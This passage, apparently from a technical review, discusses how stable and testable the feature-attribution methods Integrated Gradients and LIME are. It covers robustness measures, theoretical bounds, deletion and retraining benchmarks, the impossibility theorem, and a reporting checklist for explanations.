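That ratio does not describe changes in individual explanations, because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. If a new seed raises one photograph's score from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers another's from 0.6 to 0.4, both explanations have changed a lot, but the average stays at 0.5. Averaging over 1,735 photographs reduces independent errors of this kind by a factor of about 42, the square root of 1,735, so a typical variation of 0.043 per photograph becomes about 0.001 in the average.

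Changing the number of superpixels tends to move many photographs' scores in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel its effect. If it moves the average 130.5 times as much as the seed does, the shift is roughly 0.14, about three times the seed's typical effect on a single photograph. The number of superpixels still matters more than the seed, but for a single explanation the difference is much smaller than 130 times. When a paper reports only a method's average scores, readers may not see that its individual explanations are unstable.

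### What the study tested for Integrated Gradients

Bansal and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients much less extensively. According to the supplement to *SAM*, they fixed the number of interpolation points at 100 and varied only the number of trials, or complete runs whose results they averaged. They used 0, 10, 50 and 100 trials, where 0 meant plain gradient times input.

Bansal and colleagues compared each map for an ordinary network with the gradient-times-input map for its robust counterpart. In their ResNet-50 example, SSIM rose from 0.79 with no trials to 0.86 with 10 and 0.88 with 100, and the averages over all the photographs also rose. They warn that such smoothing can make two quite different networks look alike.

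Most of the rise in the example came from switching from gradient times input to Integrated Gradients. Going from 10 to 100 trials added only 0.01. The supplement's formula allows each trial its own baseline, but the study did not compare step counts or systematically vary the baseline, so it can't show whether Integrated Gradients is sensitive to either.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how fast an explanation $e$ can change around an input $x$:

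$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

The ratio divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between their inputs. A search looks for the nearby input with the highest ratio. In the experiments, that input could differ from the original by up to 0.1 in each feature. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the search uses similar records from the test set instead.

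On a simple two-feature problem, LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, small changes to the input altered the explanations from every method tested, including Integrated Gradients, and altered LIME's most. LIME's worse result can't be put down to a longer search, because the search used only 40 attempts to find a change with a large effect on LIME, compared with 200 for Integrated Gradients.

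LIME's randomness may explain part of this instability. With a standard error of 0.013, two runs on the same input typically give coefficients that differ by about 0.018. If two inputs are 0.001 apart, that difference alone produces a ratio of 18 between the change in coefficients and the change in input. Using the same seed for both runs would largely remove this effect, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't report doing so. For tabular data, the LIME package's bins can also raise the ratio. Coefficients jump at a bin's edge, so two inputs on either side of it can give an arbitrarily high ratio if they are close enough together.

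In their most striking example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff left a ResNet's probability for the breed almost the same (0.7308 before, 0.7307 after), but the two explanations looked very different. The explanations were plain gradient maps, so the example doesn't show that Integrated Gradients or LIME would have changed as much.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested Integrated Gradients (with 100 steps), plain gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, on 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly. In a mild test, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 pixel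 image would share only about 2%, so much of the original ranking survived.

Ghorbani and colleagues also searched for the small changes that would disturb each explanation most. These had a larger effect than random noise, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. More generally, people can deliberately make explanations misleading, as Sarpong and Commey also describe.

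### Whose fault the change is

A gradient map describes the network's sensitivity at one input. If the map differs after the input changes, both maps can be correct, because the network's sensitivity has changed too. Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude from such differences that the methods are broken. For a change $\delta$ in the input, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. A linear model's second derivatives are all zero, so its gradient never changes. In a strongly curved network with many inputs, tiny changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the gradient.

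The robust networks in the 2020 study support this view. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the photographs, the gradient maps of the robust networks stayed more similar than those of the ordinary ones, with an average Spearman correlation about 36 times higher. The explanation method was the same, so the difference must have come from the networks.

Even so, an explanation that correctly describes the model can be the wrong one to show. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that uses both the object and scattered background noise, where the relevant noise differs from picture to picture. An engineer debugging the classifier should see the noise, because the classifier uses it. Someone who wants to learn about the objects would be better served by an explanation that leaves the noise out. For that purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation should be at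 least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable.

An explanation can also look unstable in a test because the model's prediction changed. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that when they added random noise of up to 0.05 to an image's pixels, the model misclassified about half of the resulting copies. Explanations should differ when predictions do, so they count two inputs as similar only if the model gives them the same class and similar scores. They trained one good and one poor network on each of three image datasets. An older measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the good and poor networks, but theirs ranked them in the same order for both.

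Integrated Gradients had low robustness but high fidelity, meaning that its scores predicted the effect of removing pixels well. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and had the lowest fidelity. However, Kiourti and colleagues define similar outputs loosely, allowing the predicted class's logit (its score before the softmax) to change by 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of that class by 148. Some of the instability they attribute to Integrated Gradients could therefore come from the model.

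*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found a similar pattern for LIME, using logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough to check explanations against. LIME seemed the least robust of three methods and also the most accurate. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable.

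### How the measures exaggerate or hide change

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that common measures of robustness make explanations look more fragile than they are. If every high-scoring pixel moves one place to the right, the old and new sets of top pixels may barely overlap, although the map would look the same to a person. Kamath and colleagues propose counting a top pixel as preserved if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map.

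Integrated Gradients appears much more stable when its top pixels are allowed to shift slightly. On MNIST digits, after the most disruptive small changes that a search could find, it kept nearly 40% of its top 100 pixels in exactly the same position and more than 90% to within one pixel. On ImageNet photographs with random noise and a ResNet-50, it kept 26% of its top 1,000 pixels exactly and 71% to within three pixels.

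The criticism is fair, but the new measure can exaggerate stability. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the one-pixel neighbourhoods of 100 scattered pixels cover most of them. Two random sets of 100 pixels would therefore agree by about 70% on this measure, compared with 13% when positions must match exactly. For the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, with a margin of three pixels, random sets would agree by about 63%, not far below the 71% in the experiment. Real attributions cluster, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, so each result needs a comparison with unrelated maps of the same shape.

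Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps made before and after a disturbance. They report that 70% of responses agreed with the new measure and 30% with the old one. But they counted a response for the old measure only if the person preferred the original map. They counted it for the new one if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant, or preferred the disturbed map. The survey suggests that people tolerate small shifts, but it doesn't show how large a margin a measure should allow. Such a margin can't be applied to tables, because a column has no meaningful neighbours.

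Other measures can also give unrelated explanations scores above zero. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) tests Integrated Gradients and LIME on two language models after small wording changes. One of its measures is the overlap between the top half of the words in each explanation, which averages 50% for two random rankings. Another sets negative rank correlations to zero, so unrelated rankings average slightly above zero. In the 2020 study, LIME's maps scored highly on edge similarity even when their SSIM was low, probably because the maps being compared had the same superpixel outlines.

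The choice of measure can reverse a finding. In the 2020 study, adversarial training made ImageNet gradient maps more stable under noise by all three measures. Kamath and colleagues measured the exact overlap of top pixels and found that adversarial training lowered it from 38% to 17% for plain gradients and from 26% to 19% for Integrated Gradients.

### What theory guarantees

Methods that remove features, as LIME does, have a mathematical limit on how much a small input change can alter their scores. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that for several such methods

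$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\phi$ is the list of scores, $d$ is the number of features and $L$ is the largest rate at which the model's output can change. This version applies when the method replaces removed features with fixed values or draws them independently of the features that remain. Drawing realistic values that depend on the remaining features gives a weaker guarantee.

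The methods covered include the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. LIME with equal weights gives exactly this value. By the paper's calculations, LIME with its usual kernel widths comes very close to it for 10 to 25 features, so the bound is a reasonable guide to LIME as well.

For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, $L$ is 1 and the two inputs in the table are 0.014 apart, so the bound is 0.04. LIME's scores changed by 0.014, which is within the bound, while the Integrated Gradients scores changed by 1.41. The theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, because gradient methods require the model's gradient to change slowly, as well as its output, and this function's gradient jumps where $x_1 = x_2$.

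The paper describes the bounds in its guarantee as worst cases that are often far too pessimistic. Sampling error adds a further term to them. The bounds can't cover LIME's default treatment of tabular data, where a coefficient jumps at the edge of a bin.

Still, the theorem suggests that a smoother model will have more stable explanations. The paper confirmed this for Shapley values, a related kind of removal-based score, by training networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) applies a similar approach to gradient methods, aiming to reduce the curvature of the function the network learns. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace the worst case with a probability. They use the probability that the model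 is smooth around similar inputs to derive a lower bound on the probability that those inputs get similar explanations.

Changing the explanation method can also make explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the scores of SmoothGrad and C-LIME change by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of change in the input, where $G$ is the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the spread of the samples. For the saturated function, that limit falls from 2 at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 0.125 at $\sigma = 4$. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses random noise, and produces maps guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the input below a certain size.

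### Slightly different models

The 2023 paper proves a similar bound for changes to the model. If no output changes by more than some amount, the length of the change in the vector of scores is at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times that amount, where $d$ is the number of features. For example, if an engineer compresses a model with ten features and no output changes by more than 0.001, the length of the change in scores is at most about 0.0063. For methods that use unrealistic combinations of features, the bound requires the outputs to stay close on those combinations too.

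Integrated Gradients attributions can change greatly even when a model's outputs barely change. Adding $0.001\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ to any model of two features changes no output by more than 0.001. But at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), it adds 1 to the attribution of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from that of $x_2$, because the added term is steep everywhere along the path. LIME's coefficients change by less than 0.001 when removed features are set to 0. Few real models contain such a term, but two models can agree on every prediction to within 0.001 and still have very different gradients.

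The opposite fault is an explanation that hardly changes when the model does. The 2023 paper replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones, layer by layer. On wine data, the scores from removal-based methods diverged from the original scores faster than those from Integrated Gradients.

Using rank correlation as the measure can account for part of that apparent persistence. *A Note about* (2018) examines earlier results on MNIST in which the rank correlation stayed close to 1 as the network became random. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero under both the original and randomized networks. If 80% of the pixels are black, two otherwise unrelated sets of attribution sizes have a rank correlation of about 0.98 because the same pixels rank lowest in both. The paper recommends comparing only the pixels that differ from the baseline.

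Separately trained networks give a more realistic test. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compares maps from two InceptionV3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The SSIM between the two networks' maps was below 0.5 for some methods, including a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, and above 0.5 for four others. The paper treats similarity across networks as desirable but not required. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image, and a good explanation would then show the difference.

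However, different maps don't prove that the networks work differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the top features of equally accurate models that predict the same class for the same input. It treats low agreement as evidence that the models rely on different features, but not as proof that they use different mechanisms.

A model is usually retrained and its explanation rerun together, so both seeds change at once and it is unclear which one changed the scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two effects by using one seed for training and another for the explanation. The same procedure would work for LIME. More samples should help if the scores vary while the model stays fixed, but not if they vary only when the model is retrained. In that case, a rejected applicant's explanation may depend on which of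 several equally accurate models the bank kept.

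## Whether any test can show which explanation is correct

Nobody knows the right explanation of a real network's prediction, so a test of explanations has to measure something else. Researchers have removed the highest-scoring features, retrained networks without them, scrambled the networks' weights and planted clues in the data. These tests can expose some bad explanations, but they are much less useful for choosing settings, such as a black or blurred baseline or one of two kernel widths.

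### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest really affect the output:

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few pixels, with a value meant to carry no information.
3. Record the model's output for the class in question.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the input is left.
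5. Plot the recorded outputs and measure the area under the curve.

The deletion test replaces features with substitute values, starting with the highest attribution, and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. A small area is good because it means the output fell quickly. The insertion test starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the real features in the same order, so a large area is good. Both tests depend only on the order of the features, so attributions of 0.5 and 0.3 for two features get the same result as 0.7 and 0.1.

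The second step brings back the problem of the baseline, since the test needs a replacement value too. Take the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), where the output is 8:

| Replacement for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Outputs if $x_1$ goes first | Outputs if $x_2$ goes first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5, then 0 | 3, then 0 | $x_2$ first |
| 0 and 4 | 5, then 4 | 7, then 4 | $x_1$ first |

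With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 3 and 5, which rank the features in the winning order for the first row. Changing the baseline to (0, 4) gives 3 and 1, which produces the winning order for the second row. In any linear model, the best possible ranking sorts the features by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient and $r_i$ the replacement value. This quantity is the Integrated Gradients attribution when the replacement values are the baseline, and LIME with the same replacements gives the same ranking. For linear models, the test therefore only shows whether the explanation and the test used compatible replacements.

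Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Back to the Baseline*. If the test replaces pixels with zero, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline is among the best possible methods for a linear model. If the test adds random noise to the pixels, they conclude that the plain gradient is best. Their second proof has a sign error. They define the noise as having a positive average, which would make the plain gradient's ranking the worst one. Their conclusion holds for noise that lowers pixel values on average.

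They also ran the deletion test on a ResNet50 network with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, across 15 attribution methods and 11 replacements. The replacements included zero, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the photograph, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that made a favoured method look better. Deletion rankings were equally unreliable for a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, in a test with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations.

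Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues don't take this as a good sign, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. A method may therefore do well on insertion mainly because it quickly makes a strange image resemble the training data. DiffID subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, but in a test of 12 methods and 10 replacements, its ranking still depended on the replacement.

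None of the standard replacements for removed pixels worked well. Those that erased more information also made the images more unusual, and the ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for several images that contained only replacement values. Filling the gap with a generative model can put back the information that was meant to be removed. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will fill a hole in the snow with more snow.

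Picard and colleagues propose searching for an image whose activations just before the network's last layer are close to zero. This image removed more information than the standard replacements and stayed closer to the training data. But it is still one particular reference, and a test that uses it would probably favour explanations with a similar baseline.

Tests that use the sizes of the attribution scores have the same weakness. Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, applies many random changes to the input and compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change. For any set of changes, the explanation with the best possible infidelity score is a linear regression fitted to those changes. LIME computes something close to this, so it should do well whenever the test alters inputs the way LIME does.

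Cui and Fan reject removal tests altogether and propose judging an explanation by its attribution error, the difference between the attributions and the quantity they are meant to explain. For Integrated Gradients, if that quantity is the change in output from the baseline, the error is the completeness gap. This is a reasonable check on the number of steps. But with enough steps, every baseline has a gap close to zero, so the measure can't be used to choose between them.

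### Retraining after removal

When removing pixels lowers a network's accuracy, the cause may be the lost information or the fact that the altered images look unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate these causes by retraining. They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the dataset's average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the missing pixels probably contained useful information.

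In their experiments, a ResNet-50 normally classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

Integrated Gradients did badly on this test. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline and 25 steps on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones, whether they removed 10% of the pixels or 90%. Plain gradients also did worse than random selection. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for CIFAR10, where accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were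 gone.

Part of this failure may come from how the test handled negative scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking the pixels, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than random. Squaring wouldn't have changed a ranking by absolute value, so the original ranking apparently treated pixels with strongly negative scores as the least important.

The test also seems to favour smooth maps. Integrated Gradients tends to score scattered pixels highly, and a retrained network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. When a map marks one solid region, the test removes the neighbours too. In the CIFAR10 study, smoothing one method's maps raised its score to the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) mentions another criticism, of filling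 all removed pixels with one fixed value. For example, the new network could still recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

A deeper objection is that the attributions explain the original network, not the retrained one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An accurate explanation gives all the credit to the first feature. But a new model trained without that feature learns to use the second and is about as accurate as the original, so the correct explanation appears to fail the test.

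Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and respond by removing different fractions of the input. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last of the redundant features is gone. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but it doesn't show which of the two features the original model used, so retraining is a better test of where the useful information is than of how a particular model uses it.

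Retraining is also an impractical way to choose settings, because with five levels of removal and five networks trained at each, every baseline would need 25 training runs on each dataset. Hooker and colleagues tested only one baseline and one step count for Integrated Gradients, and did not test LIME.

### Random weights and random labels

Sarpong and Commey describe two checks that need less computation, both proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. The model-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and computes the explanations again. If the explanations hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. The data-randomisation test trains a network on shuffled labels and checks whether its explanations differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

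Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing both tests and guided backpropagation, which modifies how gradients pass through ReLUs, as failing both. They cite no results for LIME. The earlier MNIST example with black pixels showed that a test's result can depend on how researchers measure the change.

Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Integrated Gradients could give contradictory explanations of a trained network with a black baseline and a white one, and both could change completely when the network's weights become random. Both would then pass, and the user would have no reason from the test to prefer either.

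Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a version of MNIST with noise scattered across each digit, and the intensity of the noise reveals the correct answer. One network learned to use the noise and classified more than 99% of the images correctly, while another had random weights and did no better than guessing. Expected gradients produced the same kind of scattered map for both. The map was right for the trained network, which did rely on noise all over the image, but a strict reading of the test would have counted the similarity between the maps as a failure. This dataset was built to cause the problem, so the test is still worth running, but a failure needs careful interpretation.

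### Tasks with a known answer

If researchers choose which features carry information about the label, they know which ones a good explanation should find. Hooker and colleagues did this with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They then ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

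The data alone don't show what a model uses. In the text version of this test that Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers insert words that give away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and then check whether an explanation ranks them near the top. Without the second step, they would penalise an explanation for correctly showing that the model had ignored those words.

A test with a known answer can still favour one setting because of the particular clue it uses. In the MNIST variant with a coded corner, the brightness of the corner is $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, so the corner is white for a 9 and black for a 0. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the corner of every 0 an attribution of exactly zero, even if the network relies on it. A white baseline does the same for the corner of every 9. A test that used only bright corners would not reveal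 the problem with the black baseline.

Results from tests with planted clues apply best to similar problems, such as finding one strong shortcut in a classifier. A method that finds a single decisive word may still rank ten weak influences badly. These tests also usually show only which features matter, because the correct amount of credit for each can be unclear even when the whole function is known. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), the attributions (1, 0) and (½, ½) were both defensible, and no experiment on the function could settle the choice.

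### The impossibility theorem

A more practical approach is to ask whether an explanation answers a particular question about the model. A loan applicant, for instance, might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. Their theorem has four premises:

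- The method is complete. If there are several baselines, the model's average output over them takes the place of its output at a single one.
- The method is linear. Here this means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range around the input that the question is about.
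- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ReLU networks can represent.

Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP. The reason for the theorem is easiest to see with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Compare these two models:

$$f_A(x) = x \qquad\qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

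Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers that of $f_B$. Someone who knows only that the attribution is 1 can't tell which model they have. Linearity allows the same construction for one feature of an additive model, so the argument extends to many features.

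The formal result concerns any rule that uses the attributions to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". Let the sensitivity be the rule's lowest success rate among models of the first kind, and the specificity its lowest among models of the second. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss, with a success rate of one half on each side, reaches this limit. The theorem covers the worst case among all models the premises allow, so it doesn't rule out good results on the networks people actually train.

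Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's explanations to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients, with 20 steps and either of two baselines, did about as well as guessing in almost all of the tests, as did SHAP. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but each question concerned a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

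The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. An Integrated Gradients attribution still literally means a share of $F(x) - F(x')$, and changing the income and running the model again is still the simplest way to answer the applicant's question.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough to detect whether changing features by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. For one feature, their formula gives a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms with five random queries, compared with the 50 gradients that Captum computes by default for Integrated Gradients. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features changing together.

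The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, so Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable properties, is too broad. LIME generally isn't complete, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues group LIME with methods that approximate a model near the input, and the version they tested drew its samples from a narrow range around that input.

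But other versions of LIME can fail in the same way. If LIME represents the absence of $x$ by setting it to 0, it uses only the outputs at 0 and 1, and gives both $f_A$ and $f_B$ a coefficient of 1. The package's default bins can also produce a coefficient with the opposite sign from the slope, as they did for the function $|x - 50|/50$. So whether LIME can answer the applicant's question depends on how it samples.

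### When methods disagree

Users often have two explanations of a prediction and no test that can show which is correct. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They called this the disagreement problem.

A low rank correlation can exaggerate the disagreement between two methods. Suppose they agree exactly on the three features that matter in a table with 20 columns, but put the other 17 in unrelated orders because their scores are all close to zero. The average correlation would be only 0.39, even though a user who wanted the three main reasons for a decision would get the same answer from both methods.

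Real disagreements remain, and Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer an account of them. They treat attribution methods as different ways of approximating a complicated model with a simpler one over some neighbourhood. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and colleagues show that each method they cover has some neighbourhood where its attributions don't match the model. An approximation that works well close to the input may be poor further away, or the reverse.

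On this view, the gradient and Integrated Gradients can give different results for the saturated function at $x = 2$ without either being wrong. The gradient suits a user who needs to know what a small change in the input would do, and Integrated Gradients suits one who wants to account for the output's rise from the baseline.

Disagreement is evidence of a fault only when two calculations are supposed to produce the same number, as two LIME runs with different seeds are. For comparing different methods, Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both explain the same output and use the same features. They then suggest comparing the methods' baselines and treatment of missing features, and measuring each method's numerical error against a run with more steps or samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

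Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is correct, because they can share an assumption. For the killer whale image, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and LIME with black replacements would both give the animal's black skin almost no credit, because both treat black as missing information.

### What to report with an explanation

Readers can judge an explanation only if they know which choices produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items: the model and the output; the features; the baseline; the meaning of a missing feature; the path or sampling design; the axioms the method satisfies; the numerical error and random seeds; the result of a randomisation test; at least one score each for faithfulness and stability; and the known ways the method can fail in that setting.

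The checklist doesn't mention the completeness gap, the kernel width or the fit of the surrogate by name, but they belong under its items on numerical error, sampling and faithfulness. For the two methods, the most important details are:

| What to state | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Class, and whether the output is a probability or a score before the softmax | Same |
| Features | Pixels, words or columns, and any summing or use of absolute values | Words, superpixels or bins, and how the software formed them |
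| Meaning of "missing" | Baseline, and whether its values apply before or after preprocessing | Replacement value, or the distribution of the sampled values |
| Region covered | Path | Distance measure and kernel width |
| Amount of computation | Number of steps, m, and the integration rule | Number of samples, N, and the number of features kept |
| Numerical error | Completeness gap, and the change in individual scores when m doubles | Seeds, and the variation in coefficients between runs |
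| Fit to the model | Not applicable | $R^2$, and the surrogate's prediction beside the model's |

Sarpong and Commey's example report for Integrated Gradients fits into a short paragraph. It describes a ResNet-50 classifier, the pre-softmax score of the predicted class, a baseline blurred with a width of 30 pixels, a straight path and 200 steps. The numerical error is below 1%, measured against a run with 2,000 steps. The example also gives an insertion score of 0.74 but omits the starting image for that test, so a reader couldn't reproduce the score or compare it fairly with one from another paper.
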